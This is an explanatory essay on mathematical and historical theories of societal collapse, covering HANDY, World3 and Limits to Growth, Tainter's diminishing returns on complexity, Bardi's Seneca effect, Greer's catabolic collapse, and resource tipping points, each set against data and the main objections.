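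The same paper also tests late attempts to prevent collapse. In one run heading for collapse, a sharp cut in harvesting shortly before the crash only postponed extinction. When people cut their consumption at the same moment, the population survived at a lower level, and it persisted even after they returned to their old habits. The same attempt made slightly later would have failed. Consumption here includes services such as health care and education, and according to the paper, such a cut could mean hardship for a generation or more. If nature's capacity to regrow was permanently damaged, the population often could not recover.

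### Objections and the authors' defence

Some early criticism of HANDY was political. Grammaticos and colleagues recall that many readers took the division into elites and commoners as a political statement, and that the article had to carry a NASA disclaimer calling it an independent study. Several of the model's assumptions are also open to question, regardless of its political implications.

People in HANDY never change their behaviour. They do not have fewer children when stores run low, protect a shrinking forest or overthrow the elites. The inequality factor κ stays fixed within each run, which Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) reviews models in which behaviour and environment affect each other. Reacting does not always help, and in Pezzey and Anderies's model hungry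 islanders made their crash worse by working harder.

HANDY also has no prices. In a market, a scarce resource usually becomes more expensive, which encourages people to use less of it or find a substitute. This is a strong objection to applying the model to modern economies, but a weaker one for a kingdom that collected grain as tax and handed out rations.

HANDY also leaves out invention. Motesharrei and colleagues reply that better technology makes each unit of a resource go further but also tends to increase how much people extract and consume, so they assume that the two effects cancel out. They can, but there is no reason why they should always do so exactly. *A HANDY-type model with non renewable resources* takes a middle position, in which human ingenuity replaces used-up resources, but only up to a maximum rate.

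The treatment of elites is a more serious problem for the conclusion about inequality. Motesharrei and colleagues describe them as managers and supervisors, but in the equations they add nothing to the harvest, so a modelled society can only lose by having them. If real elites organised irrigation, defence or grain storage, removing them could reduce output, and some level of inequality might support more people than none. The model cannot test this because its equations exclude the possibility.

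Finally, researchers have done little to fit HANDY to historical data. Sendera (2019), in *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model*, compared methods of estimating the model's parameters, but the "ground truth" seems to have been a run of HANDY itself. Such a test can show that the methods recover known values, but it provides no evidence about Rome or the Maya.

Motesharrei and colleagues reply that they built HANDY for "thought experiments" about how collapse might work, not to describe individual cases. Patry and colleagues, who include all three original authors, restrict the model to societies between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. This is a fair defence of a four-equation model, and the effect of stored wealth is a good example of what such a model can show.

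The 2014 paper also describes the unequal runs as the closest to "the reality of our world today", and gives the Maya as an example of collapse through inequality and Easter Island as an example of collapse through exhausted nature. The genetic evidence has since made the Easter Island crash very unlikely. The Maya population stayed low after the forest grew back. HANDY predicts this for a collapse caused by inequality, but so does Demarest's explanation that trade shifted to the coasts.

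## World3 and the forecast for industrial society

HANDY was designed for farming societies. The best-known model of how an industrial society might collapse is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business people and officials. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used it to simulate the years 1900 to 2100 under about a dozen sets of assumptions. In most runs, the world's economy and population grow, peak and then fall steeply.

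They call this pattern "overshoot and collapse" but, unlike Tainter, they set no time limit. In *Beyond the Limits* (1992), Meadows, Meadows and Randers restated the warning that if growth continued unchanged, the most probable result would be "a sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

### How World3 works

World3 has five linked sectors: population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Industrial capital means factories and machines, which make consumer goods and the fertiliser, tractors and hospital equipment that food and health depend on. The model treats the world as a single place, with no separate countries. Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, count 12 basic quantities that World3 tracks over time, compared with four in HANDY.

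About a hundred causal links connect the sectors, and the evidence for them varies. Meadows and colleagues had hardly any global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, for example. They tried several curves and found that the choice made little difference to the overall pattern. They settled on one in which pollution does almost no harm at ten times the current level but a great deal of harm at a hundred times that level.

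Four conditions together produce the overshoot and collapse. Growth leads to more growth, because more people have more children and more factories make it possible to build more factories. The planet has limited resources and farmland, and it can absorb only so much pollution. Warnings and responses are delayed, since some pollutants take 20 years to make people ill, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after the average family has shrunk below two children. Finally, exceeding a limit can lower it, as when farmers work the soil so hard that it washes away.

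Without the delays, growth could slow before it passed the limit. If passing the limit did not also damage it, the world might fall back only to the level it could originally have supported.

### The standard run

In the standard run, people keep the values and policies of the period from 1900 to 1970. Meadows and colleagues assumed that in 1970 the world had enough non-renewable resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. The stock runs out much sooner if use keeps growing. If it would last R years at today's rate and use grows at a rate g, it actually lasts

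T = ln(1 + gR)/g

With growth of 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years. Doubling the supply adds only 16 more.

In World3, economic problems begin well before resources run out. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) explains that the model assigns only 5 per cent of capital to extracting resources until about half of the original stock has gone. By the time 30 per cent is left, extraction takes up 50 per cent of capital. If resource use grew by 4 per cent a year throughout, the stock would fall from 50 to 30 per cent of its original size in about eight years.

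Suppose an economy has 100 factories and seven wear out each year. Some of the factories serve the mines. Each of the others produces enough each year, after people have consumed their share, to build a twelfth of a new factory. If five factories serve the mines, the other 95 can build almost eight new ones a year, and the economy grows. If 16 serve the mines, the other 84 can build seven, just enough to replace those that wear out, and growth stops. If 50 serve the mines, the other 50 can build about four, and the economy loses almost 3 per cent of its factories a year.

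In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply around 2015. Farms then receive less fertiliser and machinery, so food per person falls, and health services deteriorate. The death rate rises from about 2020, and the population starts to shrink around 2030. The population peaks at seven billion, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, which takes the figure from the model's technical report.

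Turner puts the fall in population at about half a billion per decade. From a peak of seven billion, that is about 0.7 per cent a year, similar to the lower estimate for the US Southwest after 1250. Industry declines much faster than population, and average living standards end up close to those of the early twentieth century.

Meadows and colleagues then tested whether technology could prevent the collapse. They added improvements one after another, most of them starting in 1975:

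| Change to the standard run | What ended growth |
| --- | --- |
| None | Rising cost of extracting resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| All of the above, and a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage, once farmland ran out |
| All of the above, and twice the crop yields | Pollution, because industrial output quadrupled |
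| All of the above, and perfect birth control | Food shortage, depleted resources and pollution together |

Each improvement allowed growth to continue until it met another limit, and in every case growth ended before 2100.

### The run that levels off

Meadows and colleagues could prevent collapse in World3 only by stopping the growth of both population and industrial capital. In their most stable run, births equal deaths from 1975. Industrial capital grows until 1990, after which investment only replaces what wears out.

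The run also includes other changes starting in 1975. Per unit of output, industry uses a quarter of the resources and causes a quarter of the pollution that it did in 1970. People choose more education and health care and fewer manufactured goods. Investment goes into feeding everyone and protecting the soil, and manufacturers build machines to last longer. The population settles slightly above its 1970s level, with more than twice as much food per person as in 1970 and an average income about half that of the United States at the time.

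Meadows and colleagues admit that making births equal deaths is "as mathematically simple as it is socially complicated". In a milder version, couples have effective birth control and want two children on average, and industrial output per person stays at about its 1975 level. The population then grows much larger before levelling off.

When the milder policies begin in 2000 instead of 1975, people use as many resources during the 25-year delay as they would have used in the 125 years to 2100 with the earlier start. As with Pezzey and Anderies's tax on Easter Island, this result does not show that people would adopt the policies in time.

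### Fifty years of data

Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with data from 1970 to 2010 and found that the standard run fitted best. Population and food per person followed it fairly closely, while carbon dioxide, which Turner used to represent pollution, rose somewhat more slowly than the model's pollution. The data are least certain for resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, because the result depends on how much fossil fuel the world started with. A low estimate fits the standard run, but a high one fits a run with much better technology.

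Turner also tested the mechanism directly, using the energy return on investment, the energy a fuel provides divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If machines in the energy industry use about as much energy as machines elsewhere, the share of capital that goes into extraction is roughly

1 / energy return on investment

Estimates of the return for oil range from 10 to 20, which implies a share of 5 to 10 per cent. This agrees with World3's assumption for a resource about half used up. However, a share of 50 per cent would require the return to fall to 2. The estimates therefore support the early part of the cost curve, but not the steep rise that causes the collapse.

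Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. The percentages below show how far the model was above or below the real figure at the end of the data:

| | Standard run | Double resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
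| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Number of closest fits, including ties | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Later outcome | Collapse from resource depletion | Collapse from pollution | Moderate decline | Population and welfare level off |

The two scenarios that fitted best hardly differ before 2020, yet one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Herrington concludes that the data do not show which is more likely.

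Herrington also compared rates of change, which World3 matched less well. The figures imply that during the last five years of data, food per person was already falling in all four scenarios and human welfare was falling in the standard run, while both were still rising in reality. Herrington notes that small changes in the real figures can exaggerate such mismatches, but this would not explain why the modelled values moved in the wrong direction. World3 matched the levels reached after decades of growth better than it matched the timing of the downturn.

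Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3 to fit the data better. They had a computer vary 35 parameters, the fixed numbers in the equations, and list 21 whose values changed. This reduced the total error by 18 per cent, from 0.3318 to 0.2719. In the new run, resource depletion still causes a collapse, between 2024 and 2030. Industrial output peaks at about the time the paper was published, and food peaks a few years later than in the standard run. Resilience reports that industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

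Although the overall fit improved, the error increased for food and resources and doubled for human welfare. One of the new values is impossible, since it puts 102 per cent of working-age people in the labour force. Nebel and colleagues also report that the starting values affect which solution the computer finds, so a different set of numbers might fit better.

### Why a good fit cannot confirm the decline

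A model can closely fit data from a period of economic growth and still be wrong about what follows, because the same growth can lead to a collapse, a gentle decline or a lasting plateau. Data from the growth period can help to choose between these outcomes only if the scenarios predict different figures for that period.

Suppose someone considers a collapse and a gentle decline equally likely. If the data so far are 1.1 times as probable under the collapse scenario as under the decline scenario, their estimated chance of collapse should rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. More years of data in which the scenarios agree would change that estimate very little.

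When Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3, for example, they lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to more than 110, and the peak in pollution moved about 50 years later. The recalibrated model fitted the past slightly better than the original. Half a century of data was therefore compatible with two dates for the pollution peak, about 50 years apart.

The modellers themselves do not claim that the downward part of the curve is reliable. Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that any validity the model had ended where growth stopped and collapse began, because people would then change their behaviour in ways the team had not tried to model. Nebel and colleagues consider their version valid only for the "rising edge".

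The case for a collapse therefore depends on whether the mechanisms are realistic, including how steeply extraction costs rise and how quickly people can respond. In *Limits to the Growth Debate*, Gordon (1976) similarly considered it certain that economic growth has ultimate limits, but thought nobody could prove that strict physical limits were imminent.

### The forecast dates and the latest figures

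According to the International Monetary Fund, world output grew by about 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, while population grew by less than 1 per cent. Output per person was therefore still rising ten years after industrial output per person begins to fall in the standard run. Total output includes services, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows no sign of a general economic collapse.

The standard run was wrong with its original dates. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated a record cereal harvest of about three billion tonnes in 2025. World population that year was about 8.2 billion, over a billion more than the standard run's peak.

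The recalibrated forecast could still prove correct by 2030, although output and food supplies grew in its first two years. Nebel and colleagues pointed to a fall in human welfare after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020 as possible early signs. Both changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic and later reversed. The researchers acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term shocks.

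Continued growth might also mean the collapse has only been delayed. Turner tested what would happen if new technology kept extraction cheap until little of the resource remained. In that test, the collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper, a shape the chemist Ugo Bardi calls the Seneca curve. This result is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to disprove, because growth after the predicted date can always count as a delay. A sharp fall in the energy return on investment would be better evidence that the mechanism was operating.

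### The main objections

Some critics attacked a forecast that Meadows and colleagues never made. In 1972, three economists reviewing *The Limits to Growth* in the New York Times claimed that it predicted many resources would run out by about 1990. Herrington points out that none of the book's scenarios turns downwards before 2000.

In 1973 the Yale economist William Nordhaus reviewed an earlier model by Jay Forrester, on whose work World3 was based, and complained that the modellers had not drawn their relationships from real data. Herrington, then named Branderhorst, replies in the thesis *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020) that the modellers did use historical data to choose numerical values.

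Nordhaus criticised World3 in 1992, and Turner objects that he examined equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them. Feedback matters, but it cannot correct a bad assumption such as extraction costs that rise too steeply, which would make the model's industry decline too early however well the modellers had linked the other sectors.

Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique of World3 in 1973. They found, among other things, that the model could not run backwards in time. Turner answers that it does not need to. He is correct, because running a model in reverse can magnify tiny errors until the results are useless.

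The Sussex group's objection that World3 underestimates invention is more persuasive. Meadows and colleagues did run the model with better technology, but most of the improvements in those runs happened only once. Cutting resource use per unit of output to a quarter offsets only 35 years of growth at 4 per cent a year. If efficiency instead improved by 4 per cent every year, resource use would not grow.

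The 2004 comprehensive-technology scenario assumes that technology keeps improving by 4 per cent a year. The rising cost of that technology causes a moderate decline rather than a collapse, so the pace of invention can determine whether World3 collapses. But the scenario also requires pollution emissions to fall by 10 per cent between 2000 and 2020, and carbon dioxide emissions rose over that period. The scenario's good fit therefore does not mean that the world is making the progress it assumes.

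Like HANDY, World3 has no prices, and the economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected that it therefore leaves out the market's response to scarcity. Turner replies that the model did not need prices because the modellers based its equations on how economies had responded to scarcity in the past. Such equations would cover familiar responses but might miss new substitutes.

The objection about prices is stronger for minerals, which people buy and sell, than for pollution, which often costs the polluter nothing. Randers later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and suggested that pollution would end growth instead. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil-fuel subsidies amount to 6.4 per cent of world output, including damage that taxes do not cover. When prices leave out so much damage, people have too little reason to prevent it.

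Other critics showed that small parameter changes can greatly alter the results. In one test, they changed three industrial parameters by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards. Turner repeated the test and found that industrial output per person stayed level for decades before it fell, so the change delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This supports the claim that World3 tends to overshoot, but it also makes the model a poor guide to when a collapse would happen. Several decades of stable output could give people time to make a gradual transition.

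### Population projections

Demographers also expect the world's population to peak and then decline, but much more slowly than in World3's standard run, where it initially falls by about 0.7 per cent a year. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, a loss of less than 0.1 per cent a year. Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues projected in 2020 that it would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100, or about 0.3 per cent a year.

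In these projections the population shrinks mainly because people have fewer children, while in the standard run it shrinks because more people die from lack of food and health care. Even if the two declines were equally fast, the World3 decline would be far more severe.

The projections do not show that World3 is wrong, however. Demographers project births, deaths and migration from past trends and generally assume that people will continue to live longer, without calculating whether the world will have enough resources or farmland to make that possible. The gradual change they project depends on there being no global breakdown, just as the collapse in World3's standard run depends on people failing to adapt in time.

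## Diminishing returns on complexity, and why decline can outpace growth

In World3, industry shrinks because each tonne of ore or oil takes more effort to extract than the one before. Tainter applies similar reasoning to armies, tax offices, schools and everything else that makes a society complex. Each addition tends to take more resources and bring less benefit than the last, until people would be no worse off in a simpler society.

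### The argument in steps

Tainter starts from the premise that societies usually solve problems by becoming more complex. For example, a society may station a garrison on a threatened frontier, then need officials to feed and pay the soldiers. A more complex society needs more energy per person, which before fossil fuels meant mostly food and human labour. People also start with general solutions that take few resources. Beyond a certain point, each further investment in complexity therefore brings a smaller extra benefit, or marginal return.

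Suppose each new government department uses 10 cartloads of a kingdom's grain a year. The first saves 40 cartloads by preventing theft and waste, and the next four save 25, 15, 10 and 5. The kingdom's net saving is 30 cartloads a year with one department, 45 with two, 50 with three or four, and 45 with five.

With three departments, the kingdom could cover the loss of 48 cartloads in a storm from that year's surplus. With five, it would have to take grain that people need to eat, and the same loss could ruin it. Its surplus is also no larger than it was with two departments, although it supports three more, so shedding complexity has become the less burdensome option. Provinces that could manage with two departments have a reason to break away, and taxpayers have little reason to defend the government.

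The kingdom gets into trouble because it adds a fifth department that costs more than it saves, and then keeps it. A falling marginal return alone is not enough to cause this, since the third department saves less than the first but is still worth having. Tainter argues that a society cannot simply stop adding complexity at the best point, because new problems keep arising and taxes, specialists and standing armies rarely shrink once they exist. This argument is plausible, but the whole theory depends on it.

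Most of Tainter's figures for costs and benefits come from modern records:

| Activity | Change in cost | Change in benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US dairy farming, 1850–1910 | 83% more labour per cow | 51% more milk per cow |
| US health care, 1930–1982 | 218% larger share of national output | 25% longer life expectancy |
| Seventeen research laboratories, 1950–1960 | 450% more spending | 100% more research activity |
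| British navy, 1914–1967 | 669% more Admiralty officials | 79% fewer capital ships |

The dairy figures are the most convincing. In 1850 an hour's work produced about 31 pounds of milk on average, but each hour farmers added over the next sixty years produced only about 19. The navy figures are weaker evidence, because a warship of 1967 could do far more than one of 1914. For health care, Tainter divides total life expectancy by spending, which credits medicine with every year of life. The 15 added years are a fairer measure, and people may well think them worth the price. None of these countries collapsed, and Tainter says the figures do not mean they were about to.

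### Roman coins and Roman soldiers

Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves, and in 130 BC the annexation of Pergamon, a kingdom in what is now Turkey, doubled the state's budget. By the time of Augustus, the first emperor, Rome had run out of rich neighbours it could afford to conquer. It now had to pay for garrisons and officials out of each year's harvest.

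Emperors who ran short of money put less silver into the denarius, the coin they used to pay the army. The table combines Tainter's figures for silver and pay. The last column shows how many pure silver coins the pay was worth, assuming the coin's weight stayed the same.

| Emperor | Reign (AD) | Silver in the denarius | Soldier's yearly pay, in denarii | Pay in pure silver coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
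| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% | 225 | 207 |
| Domitian | 81–96 | 90.8% | 300 | 272 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% | 300 | 229 |
| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% | 400 | 233 |

Tainter presents both the higher pay and the lower silver content of the coins as signs of rising costs, but to some extent they cancel out. A soldier under Septimius Severus received a third more coins than one under Domitian, but about 14 per cent less silver. The pay rises therefore do not show that each soldier cost the state more.

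The size of the Roman army is better evidence. It grew from just over 300,000 men before AD 235 to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, although the empire gained no territory. By then farmers who owned their land owed about a third of their crops in tax. In some provinces farmers had abandoned between a third and a half of the farmland, and some people in Gaul invited the invaders in. Tainter also notes that North Africa grew richer under the Vandals and poorer again when Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

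This fits the theory well, but other causes could have produced the same strain. The epidemic of about 165 killed a quarter to a third of the people in some areas, which would have raised the cost of government per person even if the government had not grown. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) points out that Tainter's book never mentions the depletion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain. If the mines were running out, the coins would have lost silver however efficient the government was.

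### The Byzantine simplification

The eastern half of the empire, which historians call the Byzantine Empire, faced a worse crisis in the seventh century, when Arab armies took Syria and Egypt, two of its richest regions. In a later article, *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), Tainter describes what followed as a rare case of a state that survived by becoming simpler.

By that account, the government halved army pay twice between about 615 and 660, and soldiers came to live largely off their own land. Historians dispute how early the state began to grant them this land. Military commanders gradually took over the work of civilian governors, so the provinces needed fewer layers of officials. The empire kept its core territory and began to expand again in the ninth century.

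The economy became much simpler too. Archaeologists know of 82 coin hoards in Greece from the century after 518 but only seven from the century after 711, according to World Archaeology's *new light the byzantine dark ages*. In the south of the Greek island of Euboea, people still occupied only 2.5 per cent of the late Roman sites between 700 and 1000. Macmillan's *From an Urban to a Rural Way of Life* describes an increasingly rural economy that relied on barter, but in which urban workers kept their skills and institutions and many peasants farmed their own land. This contraction is hard to distinguish from a collapse, except that the state survived.

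The Byzantine emperors had to cut costs because they had lost the revenue to meet them. The essay *How Civilizations Fall*, by the American writer John Michael Greer, adds that the empire no longer had to pay to defend the lost provinces, which helped bring spending back within its means. In 1988 Tainter argued that the eastern empire could not have collapsed, because strong rivals would have taken over any territory it stopped governing. The Byzantine case shows that a state can survive drastic simplification, but it is weak evidence that governments will simplify before a disaster forces them to.

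### Why a fall can be steeper than the rise

Tainter's theory explains why a society becomes fragile, but it does not give a rate of decline. Ugo Bardi, the chemist who developed the Seneca curve, tried to explain why decline should be fast in his article *The Seneca effect* (Resilience, 2011). The name comes from the Roman philosopher Seneca's remark that "increases are of sluggish growth, but the way to ruin is rapid".

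Bardi started from a model with two stocks, a nonrenewable resource and the capital that people build by using it up. Production follows a roughly symmetrical curve, rising as capital grows and falling as the resource runs out. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert used a curve of this shape to correctly predict that oil production in the mainland United States would peak around 1970.

Bardi then added a third stock, pollution, which drains capital. With R for the resource, C for capital and P for pollution, the description amounts to these equations:

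dR/dt = −k₁RC

dC/dt = k₁RC − k₂CP − l₂C

dP/dt = k₂CP − l₃P

In the sample run, k₁ is 0.03, k₂ is 0.3, l₂ is 0.01 and l₃ is 0.015. The resource starts at 1, and capital and pollution start at 0.001.

Capital at first grows by about 2 per cent per time step. Pollution shrinks until capital reaches 0.05, because below that level pollution disperses faster than it forms. Pollution then grows quickly, but by the time it becomes a serious drain on capital, more than half of the resource has gone. Capital then loses its source of growth while its losses are rising, and at worst it shrinks by about 5 per cent per step. Capital takes about 180 steps to grow from a tenth of its peak to the peak, and about 80 to fall back to a tenth.

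Without pollution, capital could never shrink by more than 1 per cent per step, and its fall would take longer than its rise. The delay therefore causes the steep decline. Bardi notes that a stock of bureaucracy would have the same effect, which links the model to Tainter's theory.

The model's equations may even fit bureaucracy better than physical pollution. In the model, pollution grows in proportion to the pollution already there, much as foxes multiply by eating rabbits. Officials sometimes create work for more officials, whereas soot does not produce more soot. If pollution built up in proportion to capital alone, the drain would start earlier and the fall might be less steep.

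Bardi and colleagues also define collapse differently from Tainter. They count any decline that is faster than the growth before it, however long it takes. Bardi estimates that Rome rose for about seven centuries and that the western empire declined for about three, which fits this definition but is far longer than the few decades in Tainter's.

A population can fall steeply without famine or disease. Bardi (2018), in *A Seneca Collapse for the World's Human Population?*, gives the example of horses in the United States, whose numbers fell from over 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, or nearly 5 per cent a year. As engines took over their work, owners stopped replacing the horses that died.

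### Upkeep and decline in steps

*How Civilizations Fall* also attributes decline to rising upkeep, but uses it to explain why many declines are slow and uneven. Greer calls the process catabolic collapse, after catabolism, the breakdown of a body's own tissue. He counts buildings, tools, skilled workers and institutions as capital, all of which eventually need replacing, like the factories in World3.

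Suppose a town has 100 workshops, granaries and canals, and 6 per cent of them wear out each year. It must replace six a year to keep all 100. If its income falls and from then on it can afford to replace only five a year, the total will shrink until about 83 remain, because 6 per cent of 83 is about five. Greer calls this a maintenance crisis. It limits itself, because the town can afford the upkeep once it has less to maintain.

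If the town lives off a mine that is running out, its income keeps falling. By the time the town is down to 83, it may be able to replace only four a year, enough to maintain 67. Each cut saves money, but then income falls again and forces another cut. This is a depletion crisis, and it can continue until most of the capital is gone.

Many real cases lie in between. *How Civilizations Fall* describes imperial China as a series of maintenance crises followed by recovery, because Chinese farming could keep feeding people. It describes western Rome as a mixture, in which society halted temporarily at a simpler level after each crisis. This pattern matches the uneven declines at Ceibal and in Italy better than a single crash does.

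At a potlatch, a ceremony among peoples of the Pacific north-west coast of North America, hosts gave away valuables and sometimes destroyed them. Greer suggests that such customs may have kept a society's maintenance needs low, whatever else they meant to the people who practised them, but the essay has no measurements to support this. The theory also treats granaries, scholars and royal courts as a single quantity, so it cannot predict which a society will lose first.

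### Two formal models

Bardi and colleagues tested Tainter's idea with a model of four stocks: resources, the economy, pollution and bureaucracy, which includes the army, the nobility and the priests. Bureaucracy helps at first because the model multiplies production by one plus the size of the bureaucracy, but it also takes capital from the economy. In their main run, the resource does not renew.

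Bardi and colleagues plotted production against the size of the bureaucracy. Production first rises as bureaucracy grows, then falls, roughly as Tainter's theory predicts. Later the bureaucracy shrinks as well, but production does not return to the level it had when the bureaucracy was last that small, because the resources have gone. The researchers call this hysteresis. Ecologists usually use the word more narrowly, for a shift that people can reverse only by reducing the pressure well below the level that caused it.

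They conclude that the results support Tainter, but their simpler two-stock model undermines this conclusion. That model has no separate bureaucracy, yet it produces a curve that they consider similar to Tainter's. Depletion alone can therefore produce the pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that complexity caused the decline. Their historical examples have the same problem. In American whaling from 1820 to 1880, for example, whalers sent out more ships and eventually brought back less oil, but mainly because they had killed so many whales.

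*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) leaves out depletion and models complexity directly. Its society has 400 members, all labourers at first, with random links between them. Administrators produce nothing, but they make the labourers linked to them more productive. At each step a random shock, usually small, reduces output. If output per person falls below what people need, one well-connected labourer becomes an administrator.

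The first administrators help many labourers, and output rises. Later ones mostly reach people who already have an administrator. In the basic run, C labourers with administrators together produce C^1.05 units before any shock. If there are 80 administrators and the other 320 members are all linked to them, output is about 427 units without a shock and 400 with an average one, just enough for the society's 400 members. Adding any more administrators causes shortages even in average years, and the society responds to each shortage by promoting another member, until everyone is an administrator and nobody produces anything.

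Schunck and colleagues found that the society could escape this if members also switched roles at random. The chance of switching must exceed 1 in 400 per step. The threshold arises because a shortage creates only one administrator at a time. When almost everyone is an administrator, a chance of 1 in 400 sends about one person back to work at each step, which offsets the one promoted. If each shortage created two administrators, the threshold would double.

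A society can also survive in this model without meeting its needs. With a 2 per cent chance of switching, slightly more than half the members become administrators, and output settles at about half of what the society needs. This counts as survival in the model because output has not fallen to zero, but real people would starve or leave.

The model shows that Tainter's argument is consistent, but much of the result follows from the model's assumptions, because apart from the random switching, the society can only add administrators. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and defend it by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely choose to simplify. The Byzantine Empire is an exception, although it simplified involuntarily.

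### Measuring complexity and renewing its returns

Nobody has a good measure of complexity for past societies. Schunck and colleagues count administrators, while Bardi and colleagues use the size of the army for Rome and the tonnage of ships for whaling. *Fall of Rome in Collapse Theory* notes that Tainter leaves it unclear whether complexity is one part of a society or a feature of the whole, but says this doesn't affect the general argument. The ambiguity does matter for testing the theory, because a researcher who chooses the measure after the event can usually find one that rose before the fall.

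Tainter concedes that no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed to test his theory numerically. The case studies of Rome, the Maya and Chaco Canyon can therefore show only whether the theory helps make sense of what happened.

New energy or technology can also raise the returns on complexity again. Tainter's example is England, where people turned to coal as they ran short of wood. Coal was dirtier and cost more to obtain, and miners had to dig ever deeper until water flooded the pits. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump out the water, and steam power later helped to transform the economy. People living through the early stages could easily have mistaken them for the start of a decline.

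Tainter accepts that such discoveries raise returns but expects returns to fall again eventually. Steam engines followed this pattern, since a 10 per cent improvement in the eighteenth century saved more fuel per engine than a doubling of efficiency did in the twentieth. But the theory is difficult to disprove because it doesn't specify when returns will fall. It can explain any collapse by saying that returns had fallen too far, and any continued prosperity by saying that the society had found a new source of energy. A fair test would have to measure returns before anyone knew the outcome.

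The shape of the decline is equally uncertain. *Growth and inequalities in a physicist's view* (2020) argues that a basic mechanism necessarily drives growing closed systems to collapse, but the Earth is not closed to energy, because it receives sunlight. Grammaticos and colleagues' simplified version of HANDY produces either a nearly symmetrical decline or a steep Seneca cliff, depending on the values of a few parameters.

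In a 2007 study of many oil-producing regions, Adam Brandt found that production did not generally fall faster than it had risen, and in many cases it fell more slowly. Bardi replied in Resilience that oil companies can leave a declining region and rarely pay for the pollution they cause, whereas the world as a whole has nowhere else to go and must deal with its pollution. This distinction is reasonable, but the best available data still do not support the Seneca effect, and world oil production has not yet gone through a complete rise and fall.

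## Tipping points: how slow pressure produces sudden change

In Brander and Taylor's model, a depleted forest always begins to recover when people take less from it, but some resources do not recover so easily. A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system moves by itself to a different state, and the system may stay there long after the pressure has eased. If a society depends on a system with a tipping point, slow growth in demand could cause a sudden loss without an invasion or a great drought.

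### One resource with two stable states

In 2003 Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer published a model of a settlement living off a local resource, which Baller of Arizona State University summarises. Without supplies from other settlements, it comes down to one equation:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − cHR/(R + h)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | Stock of the resource | Varies |
| g | Growth rate of the resource when it is scarce | 1 per year |
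| K | Largest stock the land can hold | 10 |
| H | Number of people | Varies slowly |
| c | Most that one person takes in a year | Only cH, the total demand, matters |
| h | Stock at which people get half of what they want | 1 |

The resource regrows as it does on Easter Island, but people harvest it differently. When it is plentiful, they take only as much as they want. As it becomes scarcer, they still find nearly as much, so when the stock halves from 9 to 4.5, each person's harvest falls by only 9 per cent.

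The stock holds steady when regrowth equals harvest. Dividing both by R gives

cH = g(1 − R/K)(R + h) = 1 + 0.9R − 0.1R²

The right-hand side peaks at 3.025, when R is 4.5. If total demand is between 1 and 3.025, two stock levels satisfy the equation. The larger is stable, and the smaller is a threshold below which people take more than grows back and the resource dwindles to zero, the other stable state.

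| Total demand | Stable stock | Threshold | Sudden loss that would tip it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 3.025 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Any loss |

Demand can triple from 1 to 3 while the stock declines gradually from 9 to 5. A further 1 per cent increase in demand then destroys the stock. The last column shows that resilience, the capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep the same basic structure, shrinks long before anyone faces a shortage.

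Once the resource is almost gone, cutting demand to 3 or even 2 does not restore it, because what remains is below the threshold. Demand has to fall below 1, a third of the level that caused the collapse, an effect called hysteresis. If the last plant or animal has died, no cut is enough unless others arrive from elsewhere.

The fall is sudden only relative to how fast the resource grows. A g of 1 per year describes something like grass or small game. If demand rises from 3 to 3.1 and stays there, the stock takes about 15 years to fall from 5 to 4, and another 14 to fall to almost nothing. If growth and demand are both a tenth as fast, as they might be for a forest, the whole fall takes nearly 300 years. A system can therefore pass a tipping point and still decline too slowly to fit within Tainter's limit of a few decades.

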